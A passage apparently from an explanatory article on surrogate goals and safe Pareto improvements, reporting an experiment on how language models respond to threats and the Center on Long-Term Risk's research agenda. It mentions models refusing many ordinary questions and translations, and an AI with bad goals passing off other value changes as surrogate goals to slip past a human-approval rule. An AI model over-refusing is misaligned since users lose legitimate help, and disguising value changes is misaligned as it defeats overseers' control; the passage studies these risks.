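Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not hurt GPT-4. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

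The researchers wrote the basic prompt to correct two problems that would have undermined the test. Some models never gave in to threats, which would have made matching trivial, and strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend money on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that the three-step method produced answers for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

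The experiment tested only the target's side of the scheme. The models could only give in or refuse, and no opponent chose which threat to make, so the results do not show whether a threatener would switch to burning money. With the three-step method, an opponent would have to trust the code around the model as well as the model itself.

### Early choices that could rule these schemes out

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, but that this isn't certain enough given the stakes. Its agenda focuses on choices by developers or early AIs that would make these schemes impossible or remove the reasons to join them.

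A rule meant to keep an AI safe could accidentally prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt one. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult humans. The exception would need careful wording, because an AI with bad goals could try to pass off other changes as surrogate goals.

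The order of decisions may matter too. If an AI adopts its surrogate goal before it sets its demands, it sets them while it cares about the threats it will face. If it fixes its demands first and then builds a successor with the surrogate goal, it sets them while it has nothing to lose from surrogate threats being carried out, so it has more reason to ask for too much. Other AIs might then refuse to join. If a race to commit first leads an AI to make a hasty demand, that commitment could therefore rule out surrogate goals even if the AI can still change its goals.

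The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether giving them material on safe Pareto improvements helps. It also plans to study when joining is worthwhile, write advice for AI companies, and measure which parts of this research AI systems can do reliably. It reports that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given plenty of background, and warns that training them to avoid irreversible commitments could backfire, for example by making them delay the commitments that a safe Pareto improvement requires.
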